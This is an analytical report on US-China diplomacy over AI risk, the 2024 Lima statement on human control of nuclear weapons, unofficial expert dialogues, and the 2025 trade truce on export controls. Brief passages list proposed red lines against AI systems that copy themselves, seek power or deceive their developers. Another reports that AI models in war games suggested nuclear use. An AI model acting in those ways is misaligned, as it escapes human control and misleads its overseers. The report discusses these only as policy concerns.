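The day after the summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, raised another difficulty. Several Chinese agencies were competing over AI, he wrote in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration had written most of the domestic rules, but the science ministry had led China's delegation to the AI Safety Summit in Britain two weeks earlier. Sheehan advised Washington to find out what each agency wanted and could do, and to start by comparing domestic rules instead of seeking a binding agreement.

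Preparation for the meeting took six months. On 10 May 2024, four days beforehand, American officials told reporters that they did not plan a joint statement or other "deliverables" (concrete results). They also ruled out joint research and said that their "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. But they thought it was "worth opening a channel". Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the agenda included how each country defined "risk" and "safety". This was a sensible place to start because the usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

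### The two Geneva readouts

The delegations met on 14 May and published separate summaries. The White House released the American summary. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs posted the Chinese one on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the US team | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology | The same two |
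| Leader of the Chinese team | No name given | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| US agencies | White House, State, Commerce | National Security Council, State, Commerce |
| Chinese agencies | Foreign ministry, science ministry, planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, Communist Party's foreign affairs office | The same six |
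| Subject | AI "risk and safety" | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Role of international bodies | "Global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
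| What next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

The two texts share only a few points. They agree on who attended, and neither lists a defence ministry. Both use the word "constructive", refer to the risks of AI, and trace the meeting to the leaders' summit. Both also say, in some form, that AI should be safe and that the world needs wide agreement about it.

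The American text did not mention China's objection to chip controls, and the Chinese text did not mention the American accusation that China had misused AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that the White House did not specify the misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it involved surveillance, disinformation and human rights, subjects that American officials often raise and that were useful to mention in an election year.

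China's insistence on the United Nations also reflected a disagreement about who should write the rules. Every country has a seat there, including many developing countries that have no large AI companies and might welcome limits on American ones. China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in March 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), but the Biden administration did more of its AI work with allies in the G7, which excludes China.

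### Why the delegations did not match

The American team came from offices that deal with technology and security. Officials had said they wanted to discuss the technical risks of AI, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The arms control department of China's foreign ministry normally handles international negotiations on AI, but the ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge. Geopolitechs, written by a former practitioner of international law, interpreted this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

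The same author had attended expert discussions in the preceding months and found a similar split. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took extreme risks seriously, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would go. Some also thought China was already ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had legal duties to evaluate the safety of their models and check their training data, while the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive the next election. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

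*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that China's negotiators sought to reverse the tightening of technology limits and proposed joint research projects on AI. The Chinese readout does not mention the research proposal. If this account is right, China asked for the two things that American officials had publicly refused four days earlier.

The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous AI without discussing chips. This was difficult to defend to the Chinese negotiators because BIS had justified the chip controls by the danger of AI in Chinese hands. For Beijing, talks about AI risk that excluded the controls would have ignored the main action the United States was taking on AI risk in China.

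China's delegation included officials from its science and industry ministries and from the regulator that supervises chatbots, so the contrast between American specialists and Chinese diplomats can be overstated. On the American side, Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, but neither ran a body that tests AI models. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in 2026 ahead of the next round of talks, describes both delegations as generalists who lacked technical expertise and authority over frontier models. On that view, the Americans were better matched to the subject than the Chinese, but neither team was well equipped to settle a technical question.

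### Did the meeting fail?

The Geneva talks produced no agreement, and officials announced no shared definition of risk, joint project or date for another meeting. Geopolitechs called the talks "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but also considered a calm conversation a success in itself when relations were so tense. Manoj Harjani argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that neither country had aimed for a substantive outcome and that the meeting's value was the precedent it set.

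This defence is partly fair, since American officials had said beforehand that they wanted an exchange of views, and they got one. But they chose that standard themselves, and almost any meeting that both sides attended would have met it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone learned much. Repeated use is a better test of a channel, and the governments did not use this one again.

The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025, eight months after Geneva, although one had looked likely at first. Both readouts pointed to further contact, and in June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States wanted the dialogue to continue. He suggested comparing how each country keeps frontier models in line with human values.

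The change of president cannot explain those eight months, though it probably shortened the time available for a second round. The first round had taken half a year to arrange, and another half-year would have brought the officials to the November election. After Trump won, Chinese negotiators had little reason to bring proposals to officials who were about to leave. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

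The disagreement over chips probably mattered more. China's main request was not on the agenda, and American officials had no plans to add it. Chinese officials could hear the American position on AI risk without sending another delegation to Europe. The Biden administration could pursue a narrower subject through the two presidents, who agreed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman considered this the most significant result of the AI diplomacy that began at Woodside.

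The Asia Society's analysis puts more weight on staffing. No agency on either side had both the technical knowledge to prepare a second agenda and the authority to carry out the results, so the talks depended on a few officials close to the president or the foreign minister. The American officials among them left with Biden, and Center's post at the State Department also ended with the change of administration.

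## The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the unofficial talks before it

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024). The Lima statement was also the two leaders' first understanding on a particular use of AI.

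### What each government published

The presidents issued no joint text. In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's full English readout, which words the sentence the same way except that it has "Presidents" instead of "leaders" and "stressed" instead of "affirmed". A day later the ministry's spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which is closer to the American text.

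| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout, 16 November | Chinese overview, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| AI risk | "address the risks of AI systems" | Not mentioned | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
| AI safety | "improve AI safety" | Not mentioned | "make AI safer" |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |
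| Benefits of AI | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" | Same as 16 November |

The translator probably chose the word "stressed". The Chinese-language version, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, introduces the nuclear clause with the verb *queren*, meaning "affirmed" or "confirmed", and includes it in a long sentence about AI governance. The English version puts the clause in a separate sentence that does not mention AI, so the reader has to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences.

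The first Chinese text doesn't mention AI risk, AI safety or military AI, and these omissions matter more than the verb. The ministry published language on all three a day later, so it had presumably accepted that language and preferred to give the subjects less prominence.

### Which step of a nuclear launch the sentence covers

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, machines and procedures that a government uses to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. AI could help with each of these tasks.

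| Step | What happens | Possible use of AI | Covered in Lima? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up signs of a missile launch | Finding launches in sensor data | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the warning is real and where the missiles are going | Weighing conflicting signals | No |
| Advice | Commanders give the leader options and their likely results | Drafting and comparing options | No |
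| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons, or refuses | Choosing in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | Communications units send the coded order to the forces | Routing the order around damaged links | Not directly |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Preparing and aiming weapons | Not directly |

A machine that fired nuclear weapons without a human order would break the Lima understanding, because no human would have made the decision. The wording otherwise leaves both governments a great deal of freedom.

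Early warning is the clearest gap in the statement. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors. If software had assessed the report instead and warned Soviet leaders of a real attack, humans would still have decided whether to retaliate.

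The Lima sentence also would not stop a president from asking a military AI system for advice. Wilson (2024), in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip*, pointed out that AI models tend to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games. One model generated the text "We have it! Let's use it". Such experiments are weak evidence of how a system built for a military would behave.

American officials had earlier used much wider language. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. That wording covers the steps both before and after a decision. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, governments adopted a text calling for human control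 and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign.

The Lima texts call only for prudence with AI in conventional forces, even though that AI could push a leader towards using nuclear weapons. Jiang (2026) describes an American strategy called "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly by cutting off their command systems with cyberattacks and electronic jamming. If an AI system did this to China during a war, Chinese leaders might fear losing their nuclear weapons and decide to fire sooner.

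Some Chinese experts propose filling the gaps step by step. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks both governments should consider AI's possible benefits. He suggests that they divide the command system into stages, identify the risks at each one and agree on where AI must not be used.

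### Why China had held back

Sullivan announced in June 2023 that the United States would seek a global accord on keeping a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. American experts thought China would find this easy to accept. "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree," one told Breaking Defense for *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), before the Woodside summit that November. But Xi did not agree at the summit, and the two governments did not set up formal talks on the subject. Sullivan was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign affairs official.

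RSIS (2024) noted that a State Department official publicly urged China in May 2024 to match the American commitment. The White House also disclosed that China had refused to commit, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

Sullivan, who took part in the negotiations, provides the best account of China's reasons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. The other reason he gave was that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would have separated China from Russia. This is an American official's explanation of Chinese motives, published 14 months after the statement. In Lima he had told reporters that he could not speak to China's decision-making, and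 the Chinese readouts include no reasons.

Other explanations are inference. *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the United States had already made the promise on its own and so had nothing new to offer in return. It also suggests that Chinese officials may have discounted the idea merely because a rival proposed it. Other governments also had doubts. In November 2023 the United States dropped a similar commitment from its international declaration on military AI so that other countries would sign.

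Xi's agreement in 2024 is harder to explain. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* suggests that Russian talk of nuclear war had shaken China. That may have contributed, but President Vladimir Putin had been making such threats since 2022, and China kept refusing for two more years. Xi may also have wanted a modest success to show the incoming Trump administration. The foreign ministry's overview presented the meeting as a way to manage relations during the American transition.

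The change in wording seems a more likely explanation. China declined to sign a text about "all actions" in September and accepted one about "the decision" two months later. The narrower promise left China free to use AI in the early-warning and communications systems of its fast-growing nuclear force, and required little change in its stated views. Experts told GZERO Media that China had already signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding a direct official statement.

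### Did the statement matter?

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal" in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also values the statement mainly as proof that major powers could agree on the subject.

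The objection to the 2024 statement is that neither side gave anything up. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government already wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. They say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They do not mean this as a criticism, and they recommend the same approach for later talks because governments can announce parallel policies more easily than they can exchange concessions. Wilson was less satisfied because the statement was not binding and might not lead to a formal agreement.

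If Sullivan is right about Russia, the long negotiation is some evidence that the statement had a diplomatic downside for China. But neither government announced any change to its weapons, procedures or budget as a result, and neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

For a long time the statement did not lead to further talks either. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters who asked that he had received no assurances that Trump's team would carry it out. He urged the incoming officials to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested", he told the Los Angeles Times. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks.

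The statement gave later negotiators wording that both governments had already accepted. In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of Chinese negotiations to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that they gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, and one was nuclear risk. The sample is very small and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials had reason to be pessimistic and still rated this topic favorably.

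Sun wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. Britain and France already joined the United States in a wider commitment in 2022, so the difficulty is persuading Russia. In May 2026, Chatham House suggested that Trump and Xi could reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps build on it.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

American and Chinese experts had been discussing human control of nuclear weapons for years before the Lima statement. The best-known of their unofficial talks began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held the first round of a dialogue on AI and national security. Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue. Participants described how it works in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact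 security relations between the United States* (2025).

Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race at the time. He worried that if each side thought the other did not understand how AI could fail, each might conclude that the other would rush unsafe systems into service, and then cut corners itself to keep up. The two teams therefore exchanged memos on the ways AI can fail. They published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak frankly.

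Participants in the unofficial talks also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without revealing which country owned it. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. At other times each side wrote its own scenarios, which showed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone in the games wanted to keep a human in the loop.

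The participants found that they used the same words differently, so they compiled a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, who worked on it, said the aim was often to find out why definitions differed. Each country's definition of "meaningful human control", for example, reflected its own ideas about technology and security. The participants still disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across most tasks. The Chinese experts were more doubtful that anyone would build it soon.

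The thirteenth round took place in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, with more than 30 participants. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025), they worked on a system for ranking AI risks, compared their understanding of "loss of control", and held exercises on non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from the Lima statement. By June 2026 they had held a fourteenth round and published three reports on terminology.

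### Other unofficial and semi-official talks

A separate group met in Thailand at about the time of the official Geneva talks in May 2024. Its members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the group had worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and was finishing proposed standards for testing them.

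In one of this group's exercises, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". The players realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how it had tested the system. They then drafted standards for investigating such incidents. The exchanges could be tense, as when a Chinese official suggested a 75 per cent safety level, perhaps as a joke, and the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident.

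The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. They first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
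- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently deceive its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

In Venice in September 2024, participants in the unofficial talks asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on checking whether developers keep their safety promises. The official readouts of the Lima meeting two months later include none of the red lines proposed in the talks.

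The National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-US Green Fund. Unlike the security dialogues, it deals with chips, wireless networks and trade as well as AI. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, the two delegations agreed on a text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). They recommended that:

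- neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- the governments should discuss AI testing methods that work in both countries
- leading AI companies and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control
- officials should set up a joint technical group to clarify which security concerns trigger an export licence, and how companies can get off the control lists.

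The third round of one series of semi-official talks took place in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese agencies, local authorities and research institutes met Americans from groups such as the Asia Society. The agenda included AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### Did the talks influence governments?

Brookings has claimed some credit for the Lima statement. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation in its dialogue with Tsinghua, said the participants had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and were proud that the presidents later endorsed it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* went further, crediting five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the decision.

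The order of events supports only part of this. The US government had adopted the principle by 2022 and was pressing China to accept it in 2023. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it made the 2022 commitment, so the idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue as much as the reverse. Sullivan, who negotiated the statement, calls unofficial talks valuable but does not say they produced it.

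The dialogue may have had more influence in China, since it was the Chinese government that changed its position. Xiao Qian said that nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed, and Brookings had first proposed the dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister. These people could have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but Kahl named no official who took it from the talks. Such influence is hard to trace because the talks were unofficial. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results.

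The official talks in Geneva are evidence against the unofficial talks having had a strong influence. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, yet Ryan Hass, another of its American members, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. If the experts had reached a common understanding of AI's dangers, the officials in Geneva did not share it.

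The Thailand group left the clearest evidence of contact with a government. Its American members met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to report back. One participant said that AI would probably not have been on the agenda at Woodside without unofficial talks, because officials needed time to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and was praising the group's own work. One American assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence and did not mind, saying "it's faster if they write a report".

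Experts may also misjudge what governments will accept. Kimmel also asked six people from the unofficial talks and the AI safety field about his twelve topics, and they were more optimistic than the former officials about almost every one. In the digital economy dialogue, both delegations asked for their work to be "formally linked" to official talks in 2026, which suggests they did not think it was reliably reaching negotiators.

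## The 2025 trade truce and the technology restrictions it suspended

Trump's officials negotiated with China over export controls, which Biden's officials had told China were not open to negotiation. In six meetings between May and October 2025, the two governments bargained over chip design software, rare earth magnets, TikTok and the reach of the Entity List, along with tariffs and soybeans. They agreed to a one-year truce, which they have since extended to January 2027.

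### Geneva and London: magnets and design software

By mid-April 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had raised its tariffs on US goods to 125 per cent. On 4 April MOFCOM also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The licence requirement slowed deliveries to every country. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

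Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut US tariffs on Chinese goods to 30 per cent and Chinese tariffs on US goods to 10 per cent for 90 days. In the joint statement, China promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The statement did not mention rare earths. American officials thought the promise covered the export licensing rules China had imposed on them in April, but those rules applied to buyers in all countries, so Chinese officials could argue that they were not a measure against the United States.

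The statement also named Vice Premier He Lifeng to continue the talks for China, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to continue them for the United States.

Within weeks each government accused the other of breaking the Geneva deal. The United States said that China was approving magnet exports too slowly. China objected to a new BIS warning against using AI chips made by China's Huawei. In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens by letter to stop selling electronic design automation software to China without a licence. The three companies dominate the market for this software, which engineers use to lay out the transistors on a chip and test the design before a factory makes it. BIS can impose such a requirement by private letter, without publishing a rule.

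Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, joined the American team for the next round, in London on 9 and 10 June. He told reporters afterwards that the United States would lift restrictions it had imposed while rare earths were not arriving. China agreed to approve more licences, and BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. The software limits had lasted about six weeks, and the software's military uses had not changed in that time.

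### Stockholm, Madrid and TikTok

The Stockholm round in late July added little on technology. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the tariff cuts for another 90 days from 12 August and repeated the Geneva promise on non-tariff countermeasures.

The Madrid round, on 14 and 15 September, dealt with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. An American law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. China also had a say in any sale, because in 2020 it had added recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos each user sees, to its list of technologies that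 need an export permit.

The negotiators agreed in Madrid on the outline of a TikTok sale. In its later account of the talks, published by China Services Info, MOFCOM linked TikTok to American commitments on investment and said only that the two countries had agreed to "appropriately address" the matter. The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the law's limit of 20. The new company licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Some members of Congress doubted that this arrangement satisfied the law, which also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

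Two days before the Madrid talks, BIS added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and China responded by opening an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips. The talks did not ease the dispute over chips.

### How the affiliates rule worked

Before the autumn of 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. BIS explained in the affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025) that a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it until BIS found and listed that firm. BIS had spent years adding such firms one at a time.

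From 29 September 2025, the same restrictions applied automatically to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed organisations. The US Treasury had long used this threshold for financial sanctions. BIS gave an example with four companies:

| Company | Owned by | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not relevant | On the Entity List; BIS normally refuses licences |
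| B | Not relevant | On the Entity List; BIS decides case by case |
| C | A (35%) and B (15%) | Restricted, because 35 + 15 = 50. A's stricter terms apply |
| D | C (50%) | Restricted on the same terms as C |

Neither A nor B controls C alone, but the rule adds their shares together. It then treats C as if BIS had listed it, so the rule also covers D. A's indirect share of D is 17.5 per cent (half of 35) and B's is 7.5 per cent, so listed companies hold only a quarter of D between them. If B had owned 14 per cent of C instead of 15, the automatic restrictions would not have applied to C or D. An exporter would still have had to look more closely before selling to C, because BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign.

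The rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. They had to find out who owned each customer, and BIS could penalise them for a forbidden sale even if they had not known about the owner. If the ownership was unclear, the exporter had to resolve it or apply for a licence. BIS admitted that the ownership of privately held companies would be hard to establish, and that the government's screening list would no longer show every restricted firm.

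BIS expected only a couple of hundred extra licence applications a year. That seems low for a rule covering the subsidiaries of every organisation on the list. Many exporters would probably have dropped a doubtful customer instead of applying for a licence that BIS was likely to refuse.

The effects immediately reached Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. It belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September, citing the risk that its technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents warned that they might have to stop production.

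### How China's rules of 9 October reached goods made abroad

China responded to the affiliates rule within ten days. On 9 October MOFCOM issued a set of notices, the most far-reaching of which was China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another. The notice covered three cases:

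- goods made in China and then re-exported, from 9 October
- magnets, parts and other listed goods made abroad, if certain Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value, from 1 December
- listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets, also from 1 December.

If a German company makes a $500 motor part whose magnet contains 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, one of the rare earths on the list, the dysprosium makes up 0.1 per cent of the part's value. That is enough for the company to need Beijing's permission to ship the part to Ohio. The comparable American threshold for most goods going to China is 25 per cent.

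MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users. It would review applications case by case if the buyer was doing AI research with possible military uses, or was developing or making chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, which include all the leading AI chips. Chipmakers use some of the listed materials to coat silicon wafers with thin layers of metal, so a Chinese official could have delayed supplies to factories in Taiwan or Arizona.

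*China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, pointed out how closely the notice followed American rules on foreign goods that contain American parts or rely on American technology. MOFCOM also copied the 50 per cent ownership test and applied it to subsidiaries of organisations on China's own control lists.

The other notices of 9 October required licences for five more rare earths, for refining equipment and know-how, and for some lithium batteries and industrial diamonds. MOFCOM also put 14 companies on its "unreliable entity list", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. The ministry called such controls "an internationally common practice" in a statement that SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* reproduced. Ten days is little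 time to draft so many technical rules and get State Council approval, so MOFCOM had probably prepared much of this before it saw the affiliates rule, and used that rule as the occasion to act.

On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "critical software".

### The exchange in Kuala Lumpur and Busan

Bessent, Greer and He settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and the two presidents approved them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. American officials usually call the result the Busan deal, while MOFCOM calls it the Kuala Lumpur joint arrangement. The two governments did not publish a joint text.

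In the central exchange on technology, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October controls for the same period. MOFCOM announced the two steps together, according to Porylo in *China Lays Out Details Of U.S. Agreement*. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, says that BIS suspended its rule "in return for" China's delay.

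The White House said China would also end its investigations of American chip companies, let Nexperia's Chinese factory resume exports, and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. A general licence covers many shipments, so the exporter need not apply for each one. The White House called the general licences "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", although the licence requirements stayed in Chinese law.

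Most of the suspensions were to end in November 2026. As that date approached, each government extended them by about two months. This is how they stand in early December 2026:

| Country | Measure | First suspension | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | One year from 10 November 2025 | Suspended until 9 January 2027 |
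| United States | Entity List itself; chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | None | In force, with later changes to chip sales |
| China | Controls of 9 October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
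| China | Export limits on 16 American organisations; trade limits on 11 others | Until 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Port fees on American-linked ships | Until 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | None | In force |
| China | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium (February 2025) | None | In force |
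| China | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | None | In force |

The law firm Pillsbury listed the original dates for China's suspensions and the measures that remained in force. Ma (2026) reported most of the extensions in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) confirms the new date for the affiliates rule, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) confirms the new date for the October controls. The suspension of the gallium ban is on a separate timetable, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives its new end date.

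A Chinese company that wants to send dual-use goods to one of the 16 American organisations still has to apply for a licence during the suspension, though MOFCOM says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

### The dispute over rare earth deliveries

American officials have complained for much of the past year that US companies are not getting enough rare earths. On 6 November 2026, Bessent and Greer urged He in a video call to carry out China's commitments at once, and He expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

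This argument continues partly because China never suspended the April 2025 licence requirements, so MOFCOM officials can still speed up or slow down deliveries without formally breaking the truce. The governments also did not publish a quantity that would count as enough. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after the September 2026 summit, the White House said only that the two sides were working to ensure that shipments "return to appropriate levels". The soybean promise is much easier to check because China undertook to buy a set amount, 25 million tonnes a year. Bessent acknowledged in September that it was doing so, although he said it was behind on other farm goods.

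China also has complaints. In *Xi-Trump September Summit*, an analysis for the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, Gupta (2026) lists American restrictions imposed since the truce began. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, blocked new Chinese drones in December 2025, home routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. In August, China tightened its export controls on drones, opened a security investigation of imported office equipment that contains foreign software, and began a review of products from the American cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks.

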